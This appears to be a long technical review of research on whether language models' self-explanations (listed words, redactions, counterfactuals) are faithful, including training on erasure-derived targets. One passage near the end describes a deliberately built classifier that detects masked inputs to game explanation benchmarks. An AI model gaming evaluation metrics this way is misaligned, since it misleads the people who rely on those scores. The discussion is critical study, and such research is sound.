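| The model's own list | 19.3% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| Saliency | 30.3% | 37.4% | 27.0% |
| Input×Gradient | 28.4% | 37.4% | 28.8% |
| Words people marked | 44.0% | 50.5% | 40.5% |

Llama-2's lists were barely better than random words. Mistral's were clearly better than random but worse than the gradient methods. Llama-3's beat every computed method in the study by at least eight percentage points. The test used only about 100 biographies, so that lead amounts to eight or nine texts and the result needs to be replicated. Still, this result does not fit the paper's general conclusion that prompting is less faithful, and it comes from the case closest to how people use these lists, with an ordinary model doing a task it is good at.

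That conclusion rests on the fine-tuned models. After training on 5,000 examples, the models no longer gave the same label to almost everything in e-SNLI, and masking had a visible effect:

| Words masked in e-SNLI, after fine-tuning | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| The model's own list | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Saliency | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
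| Input×Gradient | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Words people marked | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |

Input×Gradient beat the prompted list in all nine combinations of model and task after fine-tuning. This is better evidence than comparing the list with whichever computed method did best, because choosing the best method after seeing the results favours the side with more methods. Raw attention weights, the third computed method, did not reliably beat the lists.

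The lists from Mistral and Llama-3 did worse than random words on e-SNLI. Masking "children" and "playing" in the soccer example leaves "five" and "ten" in place, so the sentences still contradict each other, whereas a random draw will sometimes mask a number. The lists may also have been too short, since Fayyaz and colleagues mention models that give the wrong number of words or words that are not in the text. Either cause could produce a score below random, and counting the words masked for each method would show how much of the gap is due to length.

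The last row of each table shows that, after fine-tuning, masking the words that people marked changed more labels than masking the model's own list, for every open model and task. On this evidence, the models' lists would have been more faithful if they had perfectly imitated human explanations, which people often suspect is all such lists do. The fine-tuned models apparently relied on much the same words as people did but failed to list them. This would not hold for a classifier that had learned a shortcut people would never mark, such as a critic's name.

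On MedicalBios, where the models were already accurate, fine-tuning lowered the score of every kind of explanation. Masking the words that people had marked changed Llama-3's label for 40.5% of texts before fine-tuning and 22.3% after. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned more cues and could rely on the unmasked ones. The marked words were the same in both tests, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a worse explanation.

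### Listed words against relevance propagation

Brandl and Eberle compared the lists with LRP and Input×Gradient and found that the lists identified the most influential words better than either method. Their test masks words in ranked order, one at a time or three at a time in long articles, and measures how quickly the model's preference for the correct answer shrinks. A steep early drop means that the top-ranked words mattered a lot.

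A list of words has no numerical scores, so Brandl and Eberle had to order the words themselves. They masked each listed word separately, put the one that reduced the model's preference most first, and repeated the procedure for the rest. The order in which the test removed the words therefore depended on the test's own results, whereas the order for LRP and Input×Gradient came from scores computed beforehand. Almost any list that contains a few influential words will show a steep early drop when ordered this way. When Brandl and Eberle masked the same lists in random order, the drop was much less pronounced.

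The result therefore shows that the lists contain influential words, but not that a model can identify such words better than LRP can. A fair comparison would take the same number of top words from LRP and reorder them in the same way, or mask each method's whole list at once, as Fayyaz and colleagues did.

Brandl and Eberle did reorder the human choices in the same way, so their comparison is sounder. They found that the models' lists were at least as faithful as the words people had marked, mainly over the first tenth of the text. Fayyaz and colleagues found the reverse on their tasks, but they measured the effect of masking everything a person had marked. A list with two very influential words and eight irrelevant ones can score better when the program masks only the first few words and worse when it masks the whole list.

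LRP was also at a disadvantage because it scores input outside the article. Many of its highest-ranked tokens were markers that the chat format inserts, such as the one that opens the text. Brandl and Eberle examined the top 5% of tokens for two of the forced-labour questions. With Mistral, formatting tokens made up about a third of LRP's selection but less than 3% of the words the model listed. With Gemma, the figure for LRP was only 6% to 7%, so the problem depends on the model. These markers may matter to the computation, since a model can need them to process text at all, but a user who asks why an article received its label is not asking about them.

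Some of the remaining differences are harder to dismiss. LRP also picked out "Reuters", "CNN", dates and the word "By", while the models listed phrases about trafficking, working conditions and numbers of workers. The words LRP picked out may be noise, or the models may be using them as a shortcut, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting". Deleting the agency names from all the articles and checking whether the labels change would show which, but Brandl and Eberle report no such test.

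The original 2024 version of the study found that the models' lists matched human choices far better than LRP's words did. Many of LRP's top tokens came from outside the text, so this result is expected and provides little evidence about which method is more faithful.

The choice of computed method can thus decide the outcome. Randl and colleagues (2025) compared listed words with saliency scores and human choices on three tasks with fairly short texts. Brandl and Eberle criticise that study for leaving out the more sophisticated gradient-based methods. Yet Input×Gradient, one of the simpler methods, did better than the lists in one study and worse in the other. Both studies used nearly the same models, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the reversal must come mostly from differences in the tasks, the fine-tuning and the test.

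### Where the differences come from

The task explains much of the difference in results. In the study by Fayyaz and colleagues, the same models, given the same kind of prompt, did well on MedicalBios and badly on e-SNLI and FEVER. In a biography, single words such as "surgical" point to the answer, and a model can find them by matching words to the label. In e-SNLI, the answer depends on how two sentences relate, so "ten" matters only because the other sentence has "Five". The forced-labour articles show the same pattern. Annotators marked "hours", "days" and "12" for excessive overtime, but for abuse of vulnerable people they marked "work", "workers" and "children", which occur in nearly every article in the collection.

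Text length alone does not explain the differences in agreement with people. Agreement was lower for long articles than for film reviews, but the articles about overtime and violence were about as long as the other articles, and their agreement was much closer to that for film reviews. The climate texts were far shorter than the articles and had simpler sentences than the reviews, yet their agreement was among the lowest. Brandl and Eberle also limited the number of words for film reviews but not for articles, which by itself would lower agreement on the articles.

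Text length complicates the faithfulness test. As Brandl and Eberle masked more of an article, the model's preference for the correct answer fell and then recovered. They suggest that a long article contains evidence on both sides, so removing one phrase changes what the others mean. The score therefore depends on how much of the text the program masks. Mehrazar and colleagues asked for five words from every text because smaller numbers missed some of the emotional words, but removing five words from a ten-word text deletes half of it.

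Differences between models are real but hard to rank. In the study of Persian texts, removing the five listed words changed the label most often for GPT-4-turbo and least often for Llama 3.3, with the label requested first:

| Model | Comprehensiveness before calibration | Comprehensiveness after calibration | Label changes without the listed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 27.4 | 38.0% |
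| GPT-4-turbo | 47.1 | 17.8 | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 8.0 | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.5 | 18.8 | 39.7% |

Three of the four models did better when they gave the label before the words. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, whose labels changed for 48.3% of texts when it listed the words first. A label can change more easily when there are six emotions to choose from than when there are only two options, so these percentages cannot be compared with those for film reviews. Mehrazar and colleagues also did not compare the listed words with random words or computed scores, so a high percentage may only mean that the classifier's labels change easily.

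The same table shows how much depends on the measure. GPT-4-turbo had the highest comprehensiveness before calibration and only the third highest afterwards, although its word lists and labels had not changed. Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for instance, it is right about 80% of the time when its probability is 0.8. Mehrazar and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each label by a constant $T$:

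$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. For GPT-4-turbo, this lowered the average confidence by 39 percentage points on complete texts but by only 10 on texts without the listed words. Comprehensiveness is the difference between these two average confidences, so it shrank by 29 points. The label with the highest probability stays the same whatever $T$ is, so the last column needs no correction.

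When Mehrazar and colleagues gave people the same test, the labels changed for 53.3% of texts, the same percentage as for GPT-4-turbo. They take this as a sign that people rely heavily on the words they list. However, one person classified the complete text and a different person classified the version with words missing, so the figure includes cases in which the two would have disagreed anyway. The annotators matched the dataset's labels only 66% of the time, which suggests that there were many such cases. Having a second person classify the complete text as well would have shown how many of the changes came from the missing words.

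The size of the units can also affect agreement, as it did in the entity-resolution study described at the start. That study includes Claude-4.6, but the other four include no model released in 2026, so their rankings of particular models are out of date. A developer can repeat the comparison on a current model by taking a few hundred texts and masking, in separate runs, the words the model listed, the same number of random words, and the same number of words chosen by erasure.

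## Training a model on words found by erasure

When a model lists the wrong words, a developer can train it on many texts, each paired with the list it should have given, adjusting its parameters until it produces such lists itself. Finding the lists is the hard part, because nobody has faithful ones to copy. The two obvious substitutes are words that people marked and words that an algorithm found by testing the model.

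### Human words or computed words

A model trained on human rationales learns what people find convincing. For the Dana Marsh review, an annotator would mark "excellent", while erasure would pick out "Marsh". A model trained on the annotator's choice would learn to give the same answer that misled the developer. Narang and colleagues, who trained a model on passages that people had marked, warned that it might invent a reason that merely sounded right.

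*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of training a model to mark the important words in a text, using five English datasets. Among the methods that used human rationales, the one that trained the marking model only to match those rationales agreed best with people but did worst on faithfulness. The paper measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the result is direct evidence that the choice of training target matters.

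Human rationales are a better target when the classifier relies on the same words as people do. In experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues, masking the words people had marked changed more labels than masking the words the fine-tuned models had listed, so training on human rationales might have helped those models. But a developer can't count on this, because *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested human rationales on six datasets and found that their faithfulness scores varied greatly from model to model and from class to class. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) also points out that people don't always mark every word that supports a label, and the unmarked words may be enough to keep the label the same when the marked ones are masked.

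Training on computed attributions is an older idea. Chan and colleagues describe L2E, which computes word scores for a finished classifier and trains a second model to reproduce them, so the second model also learns the scores' errors. In their comparison, L2E and integrated gradients, which supplied its training scores, both had low faithfulness. Chan and colleagues had computed the gradients in three steps instead of the usual 50 to save time, which may have made the scores worse.

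Computed targets are also specific to one model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a word that influences one model may be noise to another, so they build separate training data for each model. Doi and colleagues do the same. Unlike L2E, their method trains the classifier to explain itself, and it uses erasure to find the words.

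### Explaining the label the model gave

The target word has to support the label the model predicted, even if that label is wrong. Before any extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model that Doi and colleagues used labelled 73.7% of the test posts correctly, so about one explanation in four was for a wrong label.

One post in their data reads "Not even superman can save me now", and its correct label is "Negative". Suppose the model labels it "Positive" with probability 0.58. The table shows three of the seven words, with invented probabilities. The other four have less influence.

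| Word blanked out | Probability of "Positive" | Influence on "Positive" | Influence on "Negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.58 | | |
| Not | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| superman | 0.52 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| save | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The model seems to have labeled the post as good news because of "save", so "save" is the right target. If the program instead scored words by their support for the correct label, it would choose "Not", the word that counted most against the label the model gave. A model trained on such examples would learn to pick words that support the correct label, even when it had given a different one.

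When the classifier is wrong, human rationales don't support its prediction, because annotators normally mark words for the correct label. Chan and colleagues accept some of this noise because they train the classifier at the same time, so its predictions should become more accurate. This approach does not help a developer who wants to explain a classifier as it is, including its errors.

### Building one training example

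The procedure that Doi and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Have the model classify the text, and record the label and its probability.
2. Compute every word's erasure score for that label.
3. Choose the word with the highest score.
4. Write a dialogue in which the model gives its own label and then, when asked for the most important word, gives the chosen word.
5. Train the model on the dialogue, but count only its errors in the explanation.

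For the post about Superman, this produces the following example. The wording of the question and the request is shortened.

| Part of the dialogue | Content | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Not even superman can save me now | No |
| Classification question | What is the sentiment of the text? | No |
| The model's own label | Positive | No |
| Request for an explanation | List the single most important word for determining the sentiment. | No |
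| Target | save | Yes |

The full classification prompt also includes the two permitted labels and a note that the text may contain redacted words. The full request includes the "without this word" clause.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For one example it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(e_t \mid c,\, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_T$ are the tokens of the target, $c$ is everything before it in the dialogue, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If "save" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.36.

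The model reads its own label as part of $c$, but the loss does not reward it for predicting that label, because that would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

Restricting the loss in this way can backfire when the model gives the label and the explanation in the same reply. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question and then state whether the answer depended on information supplied with it, such as a user's suggestion. When they computed the loss only on that statement, the model left out its answer in 109 of 120 validation responses. Computing the loss on both the answer and the statement fixed this. Doi and colleagues probably avoid this failure because they request the label in an earlier message.

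Some training targets are weak because step 3 always chooses a word, even if no word matters much. Doi and colleagues describe no minimum influence, so a word that lowers the probability by 0.02 gets the same weight in training as one that lowers it by 0.55. Blanking the chosen word changes the label in only about a third of the sentiment examples. In the rest, the request is for a word without which the sentiment cannot be determined, but the model gives the same label when the target word is blanked.

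They keep these examples because the chosen words are still more faithful than the ones the model would have listed. On 1,000 Sentiment140 posts, the chosen words had a faithfulness score of 0.342 for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.124 for the model's own words. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.304 and 0.134. They therefore call the examples pseudo-faithful. They report no such check for their other two datasets. A developer could instead keep only the examples that pass, but these would probably come mostly from texts the model had classified with low confidence.

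The words chosen as targets describe the model as it was before training, so they can become outdated. Cheah and colleagues argue that targets computed once cannot be reused at later training steps, because faithfulness depends on the model's current decisions. After several thousand examples, "save" may no longer be the most influential word in the post, or the model may have started to label the post "Negative". Doi and colleagues compute the words only once. Their short training limits the mismatch, but the models' classification accuracy changed, so some targets had probably become wrong by the end.

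### Redactions and counterfactuals from the same word

The word found by erasure also determines the targets for the other two styles. For a redaction, the target is the text with that word blanked out: "Not even superman can [REDACTED] me now".

To make a counterfactual, the program shows the model this redacted text and asks for one word that would make the model's second most probable label very likely. For the Superman post that label is "Negative", and the model might suggest "comfort", which gives "Not even superman can comfort me now". The prompt forbids the name of the label and the redaction marker, and the program discards any example that still contains either.

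Counterfactual targets therefore depend on the model's choice of replacement as well as on erasure. On the same 1,000 posts, the 13-billion-parameter model's replacements changed the label 43.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a marker in the same place. The smaller model's replacements changed it slightly less often than the marker did, at 33.1% compared with 34.2%.

### Models, data and training

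Doi and colleagues trained Tulu-2, a family of instruction-tuned models based on Llama 2, in its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. Both are from 2023. They used three classification datasets with short texts and about the same number of examples of each label:

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Labels | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | A social-media post | Positive, Negative | 13 words |
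| SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Yes, No, Maybe | 13 words, then 7 |
| AGNews | A news headline | World, Sport, Business, Tech | 7 words |

For SNLI, the explanation can contain only words from the first sentence. In the earlier example about children playing soccer, the model could therefore list only one of the two numbers, although the label depends on both.

Each training run mixed about 50,000 explanation examples, from one dataset and in one style, with 10,000 examples from the data originally used to instruction-tune Tulu-2. The original examples were included to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning something new. A model trained only to list a word might become worse at classifying texts or following other requests, which would prevent a proper test of its explanations. Doi and colleagues note that needing these examples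 limits the procedure to models whose instruction-tuning data is public. Developers could try other instruction data, but the experiments don't show whether it would work as well.

They trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. For a matrix $W$, LoRA uses

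$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has as many rows as $W$ but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Doi and colleagues set $r$ to 64 and $\alpha$ to 16 and applied LoRA to the attention layers. The attention matrices in the 7-billion-parameter model have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries each. The corresponding $A$ and $B$ have about 524,000 entries together, or 3% as many. This saves memory and restricts how far the model can move from its starting point. Training lasted for one epoch, which means that the model saw each example once.

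Building the datasets took about 21 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Judging by the average text lengths, erasure needed roughly 1.8 million classifications per model across the three datasets. A training run took 8.2 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 12.9 for the larger one. This is a modest amount of computing, since the processors were NVIDIA A100s, which anyone can rent.

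Training may not be worth it. Building the training examples requires running erasure on 50,000 texts, and the words found by erasure scored at least as well on Sentiment140 as the trained model's. Someone who needs explanations for only a few thousand texts can run erasure on those texts directly. Training makes more sense if the classifier will handle millions of texts, or if what the model learns carries over to texts and requests unlike the training examples.

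### Scores in the one-word setting

Doi and colleagues ran the self-consistency check on the trained models with about 5,000 new texts from the same dataset. The table also includes models they trained on the correct labels instead of explanations.

| Model and dataset | Before training | After training on correct labels | After training on words found by erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Sentiment140 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.300 |
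| 7B, SNLI | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0.457 |
| 7B, AGNews | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| 13B, Sentiment140 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| 13B, SNLI | 0.177 | 0.182 | 0.299 |
| 13B, AGNews | 0.185 | 0.099 | 0.281 |

Training on words found by erasure raised the faithfulness score in five of the six cases, and more than doubled the smaller model's score on Sentiment140 and SNLI. The models nearly always followed the instructions for this style, so each score in the table for the untrained and erasure-trained models is based on at least 4,200 texts. With that many texts, the gains are much too large to come from the choice of test texts.

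The smaller model's faithfulness score on news headlines fell from 0.248 to 0.199. Here too, there were enough test headlines to rule out chance in their selection, but the drop could still be due to chance in the training, because Doi and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The targets may also have been poor, since the paper does not report how often the chosen words passed the check on headlines. Or the targets might have become outdated, because the model became less accurate on headlines during this training. But the larger model also became less accurate on headlines, and its faithfulness score still rose.

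### What the label-trained models rule out

Training on explanations exposes a model to 50,000 more texts from the dataset, which alone might have made its explanations more faithful. Models trained on correct labels served as a control. They became much better classifiers, but their faithfulness scores hardly changed on Sentiment140 and fell sharply on AGNews. Neither additional training on the task nor greater accuracy therefore explains the gains.

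The score on AGNews may even have fallen because the classifier improved. Fayyaz and colleagues suggested for their biographies that a classifier that has learned more cues can cope better with a missing word. This also makes the smaller model's result on headlines look better, since 0.199 is below its starting score but well above the 0.127 it reached after training on labels.

The experiment does not fully support Doi and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come specifically from explanations conditioned on the models' own predictions. The label-trained models never practised naming important words, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of learning about one's own behaviour from the benefit of learning which words usually matter. A model that learned to list negations and emotional words would probably do better on Sentiment140 no matter which classifier it was explaining.

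Zhou and colleagues used a stricter control. They trained one model on statements that matched its measured behaviour and another on the same statements shuffled between examples, which preserved the format but not the match. The first model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, while the second stayed at chance (0.50).

As a control, a developer could train the model on a random word from each text, which would show how much of the improvement comes from practising the format. Shuffling the word lists between texts would not work, because most of the shuffled words would not be in the text. A more revealing control would train the 7-billion-parameter model on the words that erasure found for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model's score rose as much as it does with its own words, it would have learned which words tend to influence classifiers in general, and little about itself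 in particular.

### Scores for redactions and counterfactuals

The results for the other two styles were also mostly positive. Each cell gives the faithfulness score before and after training in that style.

| Model and dataset | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Sentiment140 | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.173 → 0.241 |
| 7B, SNLI | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.076 → 0.170 |
| 7B, AGNews | 0.237 → 0.323 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
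| 13B, Sentiment140 | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.303 → 0.595 |
| 13B, SNLI | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.243 → 0.192 |
| 13B, AGNews | 0.149 → 0.265 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across all three styles, the score rose in 15 of 18 cases. The abstract slightly overstates this result by describing improvement across all tasks and styles.

Redaction scores before and after training are harder to compare than word-list scores, because the untrained models made so many format errors that their scores cover far fewer texts. The larger model's redaction score on SNLI covers 685 texts before training and 4,983 after. Those 685 texts may have been unusually easy or hard to explain.

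For a user who needs every text explained, the number of usable and faithful answers matters more than the score. On SNLI, the larger model's redaction score fell slightly, but the number of redactions that followed the instructions and passed the check rose from about 217 to about 1,525. Its counterfactual score there fell from 0.243 to 0.192, while the number of passing answers rose from about 130 to about 936. Most of that increase came from the model learning to copy the rest of the text correctly and change only one word, a useful skill but a different one from identifying the word that mattered.

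## Judging what the training taught

Training on words found by erasure raised most of the faithfulness scores that Doi and colleagues measured. A score can rise because the word lists improved, because the check covered different texts, or because the classifier's labels became easier to change. Other results from the same experiments help distinguish these causes, but not conclusively.

### How many answers the score covers

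The self-consistency check scores only usable answers, meaning those that follow the instructions. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 Sentiment140 posts in the one-word setting. The number of passing answers is the faithfulness score multiplied by the number of usable answers.

| Style | Usable answers before training | Usable answers after | Passing answers before | Passing answers after |
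|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4,600 | 4,952 | about 552 | about 1,486 |
| Redaction | 886 | 4,706 | about 90 | about 1,275 |
| Counterfactual | 529 | 4,215 | about 92 | about 1,016 |

The gain for word lists does not depend on which posts dropped out. Even if all 400 of the untrained model's unusable answers had passed and all 48 of the trained model's had failed, the score over all 5,000 posts would still rise from 0.190 to 0.297.

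The redactions don't support such a conclusion, because the untrained model gave no usable redaction for 4,114 posts. Its score over all the posts could have been anywhere from 0.018 to 0.841. A developer can compare the models more fairly by scoring only the posts for which both gave a usable answer, and separately reporting how many there were.

### The highest possible one-word score

The trained model scored 0.300, meaning that 70% of its lists failed. This score is better than it looks, because many posts have no single word whose removal changes the label, and every one-word list fails on those posts.

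On a task with two labels, erasure shows how many such posts there are. The probability of the predicted label for the full text, $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, is the same whichever word the program tests. The word $w^*$ with the highest erasure score is therefore the one whose removal leaves the lowest probability:

$$p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w^*}) = \min_{w}\, p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

If the two probabilities add up to 1, the label changes when this value falls below one half. So if blanking $w^*$ doesn't change the label, blanking any other single word won't either, and no one-word list can pass on that text.

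The words that erasure chose for the training data scored 0.342 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.304 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Judging from the method, these figures should be close to the highest one-word scores that the untrained models could have reached on Sentiment140, though Doi and colleagues do not report this.

The untrained models did less badly relative to this ceiling than their raw scores suggest. On the same 1,000 posts, the words they named reached 36% and 44% of the ceiling. The trained models scored 0.300 and 0.255 on the test posts, which would be 88% and 84% of the ceiling.

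Those last two percentages are rough. The ceiling comes from 1,000 training posts, which leaves a margin of about 0.03 either way, while the trained models' scores come from about 5,000 other posts. More importantly, training changed the classifier, so the trained model has its own ceiling. If that ceiling were 0.60, a score of 0.300 would be only half of what was possible. Measuring that ceiling would mean running erasure again on the test posts, which would take about 70,000 short classifications.

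The argument fails with three or more labels. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to an SNLI question with probability 0.50. Blanking one word lowers "Yes" to 0.36 and leaves "No" and "Maybe" at 0.32 each, so the label stays the same. Blanking another lowers "Yes" only to 0.40 but raises "No" to 0.55, so the label changes. Erasure picks the first word because blanking it lowers "Yes" more, even though this doesn't change the label. For SNLI and AGNews, a developer therefore has to check whether blanking any single word changes the label, which takes the same model runs as erasure.

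### Whether the classifier still works

A faithful explanation is of little use if the training that produced it has damaged the classifier. Doi and colleagues write that they saw no significant drop in accuracy in any style, but their own figures show large ones:

| Model and dataset | Before training | After training on word lists | After training on redactions | After training on counterfactuals |
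|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Sentiment140 | 0.737 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.700 |
| 7B, SNLI | 0.760 | 0.685 | 0.706 | 0.740 |
| 7B, AGNews | 0.750 | 0.532 | 0.743 | 0.634 |
| 13B, Sentiment140 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.773 | 0.795 |
| 13B, SNLI | 0.814 | 0.653 | 0.703 | 0.698 |
| 13B, AGNews | 0.815 | 0.597 | 0.807 | 0.818 |

After training on word lists, both models' accuracy on news headlines fell by 21.8 percentage points, or about 1,090 more errors in 5,000. The trained models still did far better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.25. That may be all the claim means, since the rest of it is about accuracy remaining sufficient for testing faithfulness. The loss is serious for anyone who wants to use the classifier.

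Training on redactions of the same headlines barely changed accuracy, so the headlines are probably not the cause. The classification prompt and the request for the most important word both ask for a one-word reply. After 50,000 examples in which the reply was a word from the headline, the model may sometimes give such a word when asked for a topic. Counting the replies that are not one of the four labels would test this guess. The self-consistency check should also exclude those replies, because otherwise it could count a change from "World" to "Baghdad" as a changed label.

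A weaker classifier could also raise the faithfulness score directly, because a label predicted with low confidence is easier to change. On SNLI, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points while its faithfulness score more than doubled. On AGNews, its accuracy fell much further, and the score fell too. On Sentiment140, both rose, so lower accuracy can't explain all the gains. But accuracy is only a rough guide to how easily labels change. The average probability of the predicted label, before and after training, would be a better measure.

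LoRA may offer a way to keep the old accuracy. Because the original weights stay intact, a program can switch the learned addition off when the model classifies and on when it lists words. The lists would then come from a slightly different model than the labels, but this might even suit the training words better, since they describe the original classifier. The experiments do not include this arrangement.

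### Longer lists

Real users rarely want exactly one word, so Doi and colleagues also asked the models for "all and only the most important words", although the models had been trained only on one-word answers. They used Sentiment140 because training had already helped all three styles on that dataset, so the results may be more favourable than they would be on a typical one.

| Style, any number of words | 7B before training | 7B after | 13B before training | 13B after |
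|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.216 | 0.451 | 0.234 | 0.435 |
| Redaction | 0.074 | 0.154 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Counterfactual | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

The scores for word lists roughly doubled after training, but a model can raise its score by listing more words as well as by choosing better ones. Suppose that for both models one-word lists pass 20% of the time and three-word lists pass 50% of the time. If the untrained model lists one word for 80% of posts and three for the rest, it scores 0.26. If the trained model lists one word for 20% of posts and three for the rest, it scores 0.44. That gap would be almost as large as the real one, even though neither model chooses better words.

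To check whether answer length explained the gains, Doi and colleagues grouped the answers by length, from one word to five. The trained models' word lists were more faithful in every group, so length does not explain the whole gain. For redactions and counterfactuals, the advantage was not consistent across lengths, so the higher totals in the table are weaker evidence of improvement.

Counterfactuals are especially sensitive to how much the model edits. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models that could edit freely usually changed their own prediction, but with edits far larger than necessary.

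Even when lists are grouped by length, the texts behind them can differ. Each model chose its own list length, so the three-word lists from the two models may explain different posts, and three words are most of a five-word post but little of a 25-word one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, which alters the same number of tokens for every type of explanation on a given text and includes a baseline of equally many random tokens. With word lists, a developer can get close to this by asking both models for the same number of words on the same text.

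### Tasks outside the training data

If the model has become better at reporting what it relies on, the improvement should carry over to other tasks. After training on word lists for Sentiment140, the 13-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score rose by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews. Those gains are about 59% and 46% of the 0.122 and 0.096 gained by training directly on those datasets.

Both tests cover more than 4,700 texts after training, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of texts. However, Doi and colleagues ran this experiment only once, with the larger model. The transfer appeared for word lists, but models trained on redactions or counterfactuals struggled on new tasks.

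The accuracy figures do not establish whether sentiment training also changed how the model classifies headlines or sentence pairs. If the training made those labels less stable, that instability could account for some of the transfer.

The three tasks are also much alike, with short English texts, fixed sets of labels and nearly identical wording in the requests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, warn that earlier attempts to train models to explain their own behaviour had shown only narrow transfer, such as from one dataset to another. They cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with a hint planted in the prompt, but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions. A developer should therefore test a trained model on the texts it will handle before relying on benchmark gains.

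### Other styles of explanation

Doi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one style and tested it in the other two, on the same dataset. They report consistent improvement across styles. It would be impressive if practice at listing "hate" also taught a model to replace it with "love", but some of the scores rest on very few answers. The table shows how many of about 5,000 answers were usable.

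| Tested style | Training style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | None | 4,618 | 4,865 | 4,204 |
| Attribution | Redaction | 3,293 | 3,371 | 4,776 |
| Attribution | Counterfactual | 4,793 | 4,266 | 4,683 |
| Redaction | None | 1,291 | 685 | 2,743 |
| Redaction | Attribution | 175 | 1,382 | 1 |
| Redaction | Counterfactual | 617 | 46 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | None | 1,072 | 536 | 1,094 |
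| Counterfactual | Attribution | 1,069 | 783 | 622 |
| Counterfactual | Redaction | 96 | 410 | 30 |

The evidence is strongest for transfer to word lists, where most answers were usable however the model was trained. It is weakest for redactions of headlines, where the untrained model wrote 2,743 usable redactions but wrote only one after training on either of the other styles. A score based on one answer can only be 0 or 1, and Doi and colleagues mark scores based on fewer than 50 answers.

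A score based on 175 answers can still mislead, because it can improve while a user gets fewer faithful redactions than before. On Sentiment140, the untrained model's redactions passed 11% of the time, giving about 142 passing answers. After training on word lists, the model would have needed a score above 0.81 to produce as many.

The effect of training on word lists is easier to judge for counterfactuals, at least on Sentiment140, because the number of usable answers hardly changed (1,072 before training and 1,069 after). The two sets may still contain different posts, and each covers only about a fifth of the data.

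Newer and larger models may need this training less. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that with each doubling of model size, counterfactuals changed the model's own prediction 12 percentage points more often. A developer with a large current model should measure its score before this training.

### Why the score may have risen

The hoped-for explanation is better self-report, meaning that the model's lists now depend more closely on what its own classifier relies on.

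The model could instead have learned a general rule, such as naming negations and emotional words. It would do well wherever its classifier relies on the usual words and fail on the Dana Marsh review. On easy tasks, general knowledge of this kind can be enough to predict many of a model's labels. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models predicted another model's labels. They often agreed with it when they knew only the task and the label names, and seeing explanations changed few of their predictions. Explanations made more difference on harder tasks.

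Finally, the classifier's labels may have become easier to change. The same lists would then pass more often, because blanking almost any word would be more likely to change the label. Training can alter how a model reacts to blanked words, though the evidence here shows a change in the opposite direction. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that small language models were much more robust to altered inputs after training on such inputs.

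Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how far a score can rise in this way. They gave a film-review classifier a detector for texts with important words removed. When the detector recognised such a text, the system gave the original label almost no confidence. Labels and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed essentially the same, but the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME's words had scored without the detector.

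Hsia and colleagues built that system on purpose. The loss Doi and colleagues used rewards only the explanation, not a changed label, so a large effect of the same kind is less likely. But the explanation and the label come from the same adjusted weights, and the accuracy figures show that the classifier changed too.

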